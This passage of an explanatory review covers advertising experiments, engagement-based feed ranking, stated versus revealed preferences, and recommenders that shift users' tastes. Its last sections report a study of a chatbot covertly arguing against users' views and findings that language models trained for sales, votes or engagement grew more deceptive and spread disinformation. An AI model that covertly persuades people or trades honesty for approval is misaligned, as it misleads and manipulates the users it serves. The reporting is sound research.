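In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) measured the imbalance on a much larger scale. Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, one of them part-time. They compared the people in different arms of each test on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers in an embedding that Meta uses to select advertisements. They counted a gap as large if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. Only 0.16% of the gaps were large in 3,204 trials that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, but 22% were large in 181,890 A/B tests that compared versions of an advertising campaign.

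Some of that imbalance arose because advertisers deliberately gave the versions different audiences or budgets. Among tests with the same goal, audience, budget and bidding rules for both versions, 14.4% of the gaps were large when the goal was conversions, compared with about 5% when it was awareness. Awareness campaigns are meant to reach many people whether or not they are likely to act, so the delivery system is less likely to pick different people for different versions.

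Burtch and colleagues recommend that anyone comparing the advertisements themselves aim for reach, choose by hand where the advertisements appear, and keep everything else identical. Only three of the 181,890 tests met their strictest criteria, and none of those three had a large gap. In 17 more tests from a two-year period, about 3% of the gaps in the embedding were large.

Braun and Schwartz argued that divergent delivery makes it impossible to isolate the effect of an advertisement's content. The Meta evidence weakens that claim because Burtch and colleagues checked the embedding that the delivery system uses. But an advertiser has to give up targeting likely buyers to get a balanced test, and the advertisement that does best among people in general may not do best among likely buyers. Burtch and colleagues advise against treating such a test as definitive.

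They also defend divergent delivery as intentional. A shop that only wants to choose an advertisement for Facebook will run it through the same delivery system afterwards, so it wants to know how the advertisement and the system perform together. Braun and Schwartz accept that the tests have such uses. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), they object to people presenting the results as if they came from balanced experiments. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) write in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that academics do this too, and that marketing research increasingly relies on these tools.

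Meta's A/B tests have another weakness, even for choosing which advertisement to run on Facebook. They have no control group and count only conversions that Meta links to an advertisement. If one version reached group A and the other reached group B, the first would win by 1,050 sales to 400.

Divergent delivery is less of a problem when Meta tests its own ranking models. A new ranking model is meant to change who sees which advertisement, so that change is part of the effect Meta wants to measure.

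### Models that predict the effect

A model can also predict the incremental effect itself, which analysts often call uplift. The simplest method starts with a randomised trial. The analyst fits one model to the people who could see the advertisement and another to the control group, then uses both to predict each new person's chance of buying. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect. It is half a percentage point for someone in group A (10.5% minus 10%) and two points for someone in group B, so the shop would now choose group B.

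Such a model needs no theory either. The boot shop could find, without learning why, that its advertisement works best on people who visit on Sundays.

The training data are much harder to get, however. A purchase log records whether each person bought, but not how the advertisement changed that person's likelihood of buying, because the same person can't both see and not see it. The analyst can only compare randomly assigned groups, which means withholding the advertisement from some people it might have persuaded.

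Incremental effects are also small compared with the chance variation in purchases. Suppose 2% of people buy without an advertisement. Estimating that rate with a standard error one-tenth its size takes about 4,900 people. An advertisement with a lift of 5%, the median for late conversions in Gordon and colleagues' trials, raises the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Estimating that effect with the same relative precision takes about four million people in each group. An uplift model has to estimate how the effect varies between different kinds of people, which is even harder.

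Checking the model requires a second experiment or data held back from the first. Analysts usually rank people by predicted effect, then compare purchases between the test and control groups, both among people at the top of the ranking and among those further down. If the model works, the difference should be larger at the top.

A large effect may still not be worth its cost. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a model for subscription businesses that ranks customers by how much extra profit approaching them would bring, after subtracting the cost. Its training penalises errors according to the money at stake, and the method also calculates how many customers to approach. The paper reports that in two field experiments, campaigns based on this model were significantly more profitable than those based on competing models. Aurélie Lemmens, one of the researchers, told Rotterdam School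 of Management that traditional methods focus on a customer's risk of leaving and overlook the extra profit from approaching them.

It is unclear how far advertising platforms had by 2026 adopted uplift models, which estimate an ad's incremental effect. The auction that Burtch and colleagues described in August 2025 still relied on the predicted chance of an outcome such as a click or a conversion. Meta's trials with control groups provide the kind of data uplift models need. Gordon and colleagues say these trials cost the company little, because the runner-up in an auction usually pays nearly as much as the winner would have.

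The way advertisers measure success may discourage platforms from changing who sees the advertisements. If a platform moved the boot shop's advertisements from group A to group B, the shop would get four times as many extra sales. But its report would show credited sales falling from 1,050 to 400, and if the shop trusted the report, it might advertise elsewhere.

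## Do clicks show what people want?

An advertiser who wants more sales can count them, so an experiment can show whether an advertisement produced any. A platform that wants to show people posts they will be glad to have seen has nothing comparable to count. It records clicks, replies and viewing time, trains a ranking model to predict them, and assumes that people do what they prefer, which economists call the revealed-preference assumption. This assumption fails when people act on impulse, because what they do then differs from their stated preferences, or what they say they want when asked.

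### The inversion problem

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that monitors what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry keeps the milk from running out, but it also orders Doritos, which the owner can't resist and so used to buy only in a few small bags. When the pantry detects that these bags empty quickly, it orders bigger ones, and the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to. This happens even though the pantry accurately predicts what the owner will eat and its manufacturer profits only if owners like the pantry in the long run.

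Kleinberg and colleagues define an inversion problem as one where the goal involves a state of mind that the behavioural data don't directly measure, so someone has to work backwards to it from the behaviour. They compare this to sonar, which records how long a sound takes to come back. If an echo returns after two seconds, the object is about 1,500 metres away, but calculating that distance requires knowing how fast sound travels in seawater, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Collecting more clicks can't replace an account of how wanting something leads to clicking on it, just as collecting more echo times can't replace the physics.

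A company that cares only about engagement has no inversion problem, because engagement is what its model predicts. The problem arises when the company, or anyone judging it, cares whether users are satisfied.

Their main evidence is an audit of Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues. Facebook's feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower for Black and white users in the United States, and ranked posts by Muslim friends lower for Hindu users in India, even after the researchers accounted for users' interest in the content. When asked directly, people valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends did not have the same bias, and people choose friends more deliberately than they scroll. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. The evidence that impulse is the cause is still indirect, because suggesting friends also differs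 from ranking posts in other ways.

The same difficulty affects programs that imitate experts. A program that reads X-rays usually learns from radiologists' diagnoses, and radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that perfectly predicts radiologists' diagnoses will also repeat the mistakes they make when tired. Developers usually can't correct for this, because the data don't include how long the radiologist had been working.

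### A user with two selves

Three of the same researchers had already put the idea into mathematical form. In the model that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe, a person views items one at a time, and two selves share control. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The model has four quantities:

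- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- W is what the time spent on one item would be worth elsewhere.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

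The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. It then wants to leave, but it can do so only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

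Suppose v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The person wants five items and gains one unit from each. Now let the platform make its content more and more tempting without making it any better:

| Chance of tempting the impulsive self (p) | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (stays away) | 0 |

The user loses one unit with each additional item. Engagement doubles while the user's benefit falls to zero, and then the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce that they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

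Engagement and benefit can also rise together. If the platform keeps p at zero and raises q from 0.8 to 0.875 by making its content interesting for longer, the user views eight items and gains eight units.

Some content is both more tempting and more enjoyable, as a funnier video might be. If v̄ = 2 + p, the benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p goes from zero to 0.55, and it falls to zero only when p reaches about 0.9. Removing everything that appeals to impulse would therefore leave this user worse off.

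Engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. A long instructional series might hold someone for ten videos and give them a benefit of 3, when a shorter series would have given them a benefit of 5 from five videos. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best policy for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value.

The model assumes that what people want on reflection determines what is good for them. Someone who thinks impulsive scrolling has value in itself will estimate a smaller loss. The model also assumes that people correctly predict how much they will benefit from a visit. If they are too optimistic, they will keep returning to an app that leaves them worse off.

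### Why more data on engagement doesn't help

Two of the changes above raise viewing from five items to eight, and an A/B test of either would correctly measure a 60% increase. But the change in q raises the user's benefit from 5 to 8, while the change in p lowers it from 5 to 2. Running the test on ten times as many people would give a more precise estimate of the increase in viewing without showing whether the user's benefit rose or fell.

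Recording more kinds of behaviour helps a little. *The Inversion Problem* suggests comparing quick actions, such as clicking, with slower ones, such as reading an article to the end. Where the two differ, impulse is probably playing a part. But the slower actions are partly impulsive too, so estimating what someone would choose on reflection means extrapolating beyond the data. That requires a quantitative theory, and psychology mostly predicts only the direction of an effect, such as that people stereotype more when they act automatically. Adding more actions to a weighted sum, like the 15 in X's score, doesn't solve the problem if none of them measures what the person wants.

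A platform can get some of the missing information by surveying its users. In the example with p = 0.75, the user wants to view five items and views eight. If the platform learned of this gap of three from a survey, it could solve p/(1 − p) = 3 for p. It could also ask people how satisfied they were after each visit. If satisfaction rises with the length of the visit and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Minimizing the gap would be a poor goal, though, because the gap is zero for anyone who never opens the app.

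Even an incomplete theory of why people click can be useful. People click on search results near the top even when a lower result would suit them better, partly because they stop reading early. Researchers measured this with eye-tracking, and search engineers improved their rankings by correcting for it, although they know little else about what a searcher is thinking.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

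*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) directly compares behaviour with stated preferences on Twitter, before it became X. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers took the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without advertisements.

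People may see angry tweets only because they follow angry accounts. Comparing the ranking with a chronological list of tweets from the same accounts separates the ranking's effect from the effect of whom people follow. The table gives the main differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Rating | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
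|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
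| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranking also amplified sadness and anxiety, though less than it amplified anger. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test whether their rankings keep people coming back. Readers did report a little more happiness (0.12), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

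Twitter's experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with the chronological one. Yet participants said they wanted the tweets it selected only slightly more than the chronological ones overall, and wanted its political tweets less. Milli and colleagues conclude that deliberate choice can't fully explain what the ranking amplifies. The result for political tweets supports this conclusion, but the overall result is weaker evidence of a conflict between engagement and stated preferences, because participants still slightly preferred the engagement ranking.

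The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and rating 20 tweets one by one is unlike scrolling past them. The study also measured feelings right after each tweet, so it can't show whether those feelings last.

As a side effect, ranking by stated preference favored the reader's own political side. A list of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated, was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's list.

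The Facebook audit had found the opposite for race and religion, where asking people removed the bias towards their own group. Political loyalty may be more deliberate than racial bias, so reflection doesn't weaken it. The Twitter result may also depend on the small pool of tweets. Twitter had picked half of them for engagement, so the pool might have contained few civil posts from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

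### The case for engagement data

People come back more often to feeds that predict their behaviour. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over the next three months these users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects this and similar evidence from public documents and a one-day workshop with staff from seven platforms. Several platforms had kept groups of users on chronological feeds for months or years, and the drop in use persisted.

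In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to visit, so return visits give information about benefit that the length of a visit doesn't. Netflix relies on this kind of link. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that its recommender optimises for signals such as plays and thumbs-up ratings as proxies for whether members stay long term. A subscriber who pays every month also has a regular reason to reconsider. But the user in the table keeps coming back until the benefit reaches zero, so a return visit suggests only that someone expects some benefit, which may be small.

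A chronological feed isn't necessarily better for people either. In the 2020 experiment, it raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The share was lower in the normal feeds partly because both platforms ranked posts using quality filters as well as predictions of engagement.

Surveys also have serious weaknesses, including how few answers they produce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video platform where a questionnaire appears on about 0.5% of video views and people respond to fewer than 2% of these, which is less than one answer per 10,000 views. Platforms therefore train models to predict the answers people would have given. One company at the 2024 workshop said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the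 real answers, which means they account for about 4% of the variation.

Survey answers also depend on the wording. Workshop participants found large differences between asking "Does this post make you angry?" and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, most answers are a 4 or a 5, so YouTube tried a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also choose a question to get the answer it wants. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

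People may also give answers that flatter them, such as saying they want serious news when they mostly watch prank videos. To reduce this, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to build a news feed for an invented person. Their feeds used more reliable sources than a feed built to maximise engagement, and the participants considered their own feeds more satisfying. But the researchers had picked people whose behaviour already differed from their stated preferences, so the study doesn't show how common such gaps are. When choosing for someone else, people may also pick what they think others ought to read.

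On most platforms, only a few percent of users use the settings that let them control their own feeds, apart from following accounts. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default, so neither figure is a clean measure of what people want.

Platforms already use more than engagement to rank content. Five of the seven at the workshop used surveys about individual posts, and most gave substantial weight to measures of quality. They do this partly for commercial reasons. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, for a random group of users. The group viewed about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years it was less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time fell by 0.5% in the first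 three weeks, then recovered and overtook that of the comparison group within three months.

Cunningham and colleagues have good evidence that long-term engagement is a better guide to what people want than clicks are. They also cite cases where engagement doesn't match approval. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows get more engagement even when people say afterwards that they don't like them.

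### Ranking by what people say

In 2025 and 2026, companies published large trials of ranking models that use survey answers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey that asks viewers to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules. A small model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%, and Meta now uses its predictions to promote or demote videos. In an A/B test with more than ten million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

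Li and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, asked viewers "Are you satisfied with this video?" The main technical problem was that answers were so much rarer than clicks that they would have almost no influence on a model trained on both. They therefore trained a small part of the network only on the answers and used its output to adjust the main ranking. In a seven-day A/B test in two parts of the app, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and viewing time rose by 0.6% and 0.5%. The questionnaire appeared only after someone had watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it missed people who swiped away at once.

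In both trials, satisfaction and engagement rose together, as they do in the two-selves model when content becomes more interesting. But the companies chose to adopt these changes, and a change that made people more satisfied but less active would be less likely to survive testing or to appear in a paper.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), tested which survey question best predicts whether people will return. All of them work at Meta. They collected about 199,000 answers to three questions in 18 countries and added each question in turn to a model that already used people's past behaviour:

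| Information in the model | Correct predictions of who returns the next day |
|---|---|
| Past behaviour only | 78.0% |
| Plus how likely people said they were to come back for similar posts | 83.0% |
| Plus how well people said the video matched their interests | 78.2% |
| Plus how far people said the video was worth their time | 78.0% |

The question closest to the user's benefit, whether the video was worth the time, added nothing to the prediction of return visits. This counts against the argument that people return to what they value, but doesn't refute it, because the behavioural data may already have contained the same information and the study looked only one day ahead. A platform that picks its survey questions by how well they predict return visits will get a better measure of return visits, which may not be a better measure of what people value, since someone can truthfully answer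 "very likely" about a habit they would prefer to break.

Using the predicted answers in ranking raised sessions per user by 0.03% in a 14-day test. It had a much larger effect on complaints, reducing reports of content by 1.4% and "not interested" marks on posts by 2.6%.

Language models let people describe what they want to see instead of only rating items. With *CTRL-Rec* (2025), a person can request posts that are "funny and witty but not mean", and a language model estimates how that person would judge each item. Its developers tested it with users of the film site Letterboxd and report that it followed requests while maintaining the quality of engagement. *Bonsai* (2025) similarly uses a language model to score posts against a written description of the feed someone wants. In *PILOT* (2025), the language model turns a request into filters and weights that the user can inspect, but doesn't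 score posts itself. This makes the feed easier to check, but its developers had found that literal rules couldn't always express what people meant. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a survey to set the weights, whereas X's staff set them for everyone on its "For You" feed.

People don't always prefer a feed built from what they say they want. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) reports a trial in which a language model interviewed people about what they wanted and built a feed from their answers. Participants preferred the new feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Those who filled in structured settings by hand were almost evenly split, so the interview seems to have captured something the settings missed. Participants in the 2024 workshop had expected language models to help in this way, but doubted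 that many people would write whole sentences when so few use a simple button.

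## Can optimising for engagement change or harm people?

A platform can increase a person's engagement by finding posts that suit their tastes or by shifting their tastes toward the posts it has. A user who likes hiking videos may get better ones, or may slowly acquire a taste for angry political clips and watch those for longer. Viewing time rises in both cases. A ranking model with no theory of what people want can't distinguish between them, and its training rewards both.

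A platform can end up with a model that changes people even if nobody there intends it. If some versions of the model raise engagement by changing people, developers who keep the most engaging versions will tend to keep those. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of this in some detail, but they have much less evidence of how often it happens to real users.

### Predictions that change their own data

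*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. They write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from using the model, and ℓ(Z; θ) for the model's loss on a case Z. The performative risk is then

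PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data that test them.

Their example of a biased coin also works for a video feed. Suppose half of the users follow hiking accounts. Left alone, 60% of followers and 40% of the others would click on a hiking video. But the platform shows more hiking videos to people it expects to click, which affects their interest. For every point by which a prediction differs from 50%, the person's chance of clicking moves a further quarter of a point in the same direction. These are the results for followers, with the average squared error across all users:

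| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the platform used any predictions | 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Lowest performative risk | 70% | 65% | 0.2300 |

The second model is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. The third overstates followers' interest by five points but still has the lowest error, because it pushes followers up to 65% and everyone else down to 35%, and behaviour is easier to predict the further it is from 50%. A later survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), points out that there are two ways to be good at performative prediction. Here, a model can learn how people behave or steer them towards more predictable behaviour.

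Retraining alone doesn't lead to the third model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. Otherwise, it may never settle. A platform that only retrains on the latest clicks is therefore not searching for ways to steer people. Comparing versions in live use comes closer to doing so, because developers then judge each version on the data it produces.

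The data can also change without anyone's tastes changing, because a new model shows different items to different people. Performative risk doesn't distinguish this from a change in tastes. Accurate predictions can also do harm. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. For example, if a bank charged applicants it considered risky such high interest that they all defaulted, its forecasts would be accurate because the rates caused the defaults.

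### Recommenders that shift preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to separate satisfying people from changing them. It represents a person's tastes and each item as lists of numbers, then multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results to get the item's value to that person, much as X does to find candidate posts. Suppose someone's tastes are 0.8 for hiking and 0.6 for political outrage. A video that is pure outrage, (0, 1), has a value of 0.6. If the feed changes the person's tastes to (0, 1), the same video has a value of 1. Engagement has risen by two-thirds, but the video is still worth only 0.6 by the person's original tastes.

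They therefore score a recommender's choices by three sets of tastes: those users have under that recommender, those they started with, and those they would have developed with a random feed. A large gap between the first score and the other two is a warning sign.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. One recommender maximised engagement with the next item, another maximised engagement over the long run, and a third also pursued long-run engagement but gave equal weight to the other two scores:

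| Recommender | Score by current tastes (engagement) | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, with all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users would have found the items worthless by their original tastes. The simulated users all started with similar tastes, and the recommender moved them far from these towards a single point. The recommender that looked only at the next item did the same to a lesser degree, so short-sighted training reduces the problem without removing it. The third recommender's engagement was 30% lower than the second's, a loss that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept voluntarily.

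A real platform can't observe tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues' method estimates them from past choices and simulates how they would change under a new recommender before anyone uses it. This needs some theory, because the method assumes a formula for how tastes lead to choices. In the tests, the estimates held up fairly well when that formula was somewhat wrong. They made the long-run recommender look much less harmful than it was, but still correctly ranked it below the third one.

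The simulation shows that the incentive can exist, but not that it influences real feeds. Carroll and colleagues programmed the simulated users to adopt whichever tastes were most convenient, and made users with certain tastes easier to predict. They acknowledge that real settings may lack these properties and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. A change in taste, such as learning to like opera, isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers' method flags unusual changes for someone to examine but doesn't determine whether they are bad.

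### The 2020 election experiments

Academics and Meta researchers ran the largest feed experiments on real users around the 2020 US presidential election. The first was the chronological-feed trial mentioned earlier, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023). The second removed all reshared posts, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). The third, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), showed users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics. Each change lasted about three months.

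| Change | Participants | Effect on the feed | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | More political and untrustworthy content on both; less uncivil content on Facebook | No significant change |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Much less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | No significant change |
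| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded share of 36%, against 54% in the control group; less uncivil content | No measurable change |

The samples were large enough to make these null results informative. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, and ruled out an effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Removing reshared posts also left people knowing less about the news.

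One reason for the null results may be that politics is a small part of Facebook. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median user saw. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) lists other explanations that the researchers considered. Three months may be too short, and persuasion is difficult during a heated election. The algorithm could also still influence people with a chronological feed indirectly, because they saw posts from friends whose own feeds it ranked.

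Michael Wagner, the professor appointed to evaluate the collaboration with Meta, said that the company had "set the agenda" in ways that affected the researchers' independence, but he also called the studies rigorous and carefully checked. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta couldn't block publication.

A more basic limitation is that all three experiments took something away from people who already used ranked feeds. If a feed has already changed which accounts people follow or what they believe, three months without it may not undo the change.

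### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested both directions without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 who finished, 3,759 had been using the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 1,206 had chosen the chronological one. The differences below, in percentage points, compare users who switched with those who stayed:

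| Outcome | Chronological users who switched the algorithm on | Algorithmic users who switched it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Consider the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| View Ukraine's president unfavourably | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

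All the differences in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are. Across all the questions about policy and current events combined, switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, as Democrats' views hardly changed.

In the feeds the researchers recorded, conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were 3% more common. Posts from political activists were 27% more common, while posts from news organisations were 58% less common. Users who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds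 of users who had never switched. They would still follow those accounts after switching the algorithm off, which could explain why the experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect.

Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen a chronological feed react differently from people who had kept the default. Reweighting the two groups to match in age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the difference, but Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out differences in personality. The data on which accounts people followed cover about half of the sample, and the data on how their feeds changed cover only 599 people.

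The algorithm had no significant effect on party loyalty, hostility towards the other party or well-being, whether users switched it on or off. The Meta studies also did not find that ranking makes people hate their opponents more.

The experiment doesn't show that optimising for engagement caused the conservative shift. Posts in the algorithmic feed had several times as many likes, reposts and comments as those in the chronological feed, but X's ranking also uses rules and weights that people choose, and Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the owner's preferences. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company, so the current owner may not be the reason it favours the right. Engagement ranking could have different political effects on a platform where the most engaging posts come from the left,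 or from neither side.

### Changing how much hostility people see

Ranking can affect hostility between parties when it directly targets the most hostile posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, also run without the company's cooperation. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which looked for eight kinds of content, such as contempt for the other party and support for political violence. Posts with at least four kinds counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some users and added more of them for others.

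The study's 2024 preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gives detailed results. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues compare these differences to about three years of change in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, with confidence intervals running from almost zero to more than four degrees.

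The two effects were about equal in size, even though one group saw 91% less hostile content and the other only 23% more. The estimates are too imprecise to draw strong conclusions from this. The two changes also weren't exact opposites, because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the user's own politics.

In surveys inside the feed, people who saw less hostility reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more reported about five points more. Neither change was detectable in the survey after the experiment. The researchers measured feelings towards the other party the day after the experiment ended, so it isn't known how long the changes in those feelings lasted.

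The preprint found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent, which suggests that a platform could reduce hostility without losing much engagement. The results also complicate the claim that engagement ranking favours hostility, because hostile political posts got no more engagement than milder ones, although political posts got more than other posts. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostility, so the relationship may depend on the version of the algorithm or on how researchers define a hostile post.

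### Covert persuasion by a chatbot

A chatbot can write its own arguments for each person, whereas a feed can only select from what people have posted. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could gradually change people's minds without their noticing. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them.

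Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The effects of open persuasion can last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of a conversation's immediate effect remained a month later. If the 21-point effect faded at the same rate, about eight points would be left, still far more than the covert chatbot achieved. But people have to agree to such conversations, whereas survey experiments assign people to them, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that these experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies.

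This is reassuring about one form of slow, hidden influence, but the experiment covered only one kind of policy, and the chatbot could argue only when the topic arose. Its developers also told it what to argue, whereas a system that learned from millions of users' reactions might find more effective ways to influence people.

### Language models trained to win approval

A language model trained on an audience's reactions has the same kind of objective as a ranking model but a much wider range of possible outputs, because it can generate new text as well as select content. Companies already train models this way. Meta, for example, trained AdLlama using real clicks.

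El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for simulated audiences in three settings. In each, success and dishonesty rose together:

| Setting | Gain | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales +6.3% | Deceptive marketing +14.0% |
| Elections | Vote share +4.9% | Disinformation +22.3%; populist rhetoric +12.5% |
| Social media | Engagement +7.5% | Disinformation +188.6%; promotion of harmful behaviour +16.3% |

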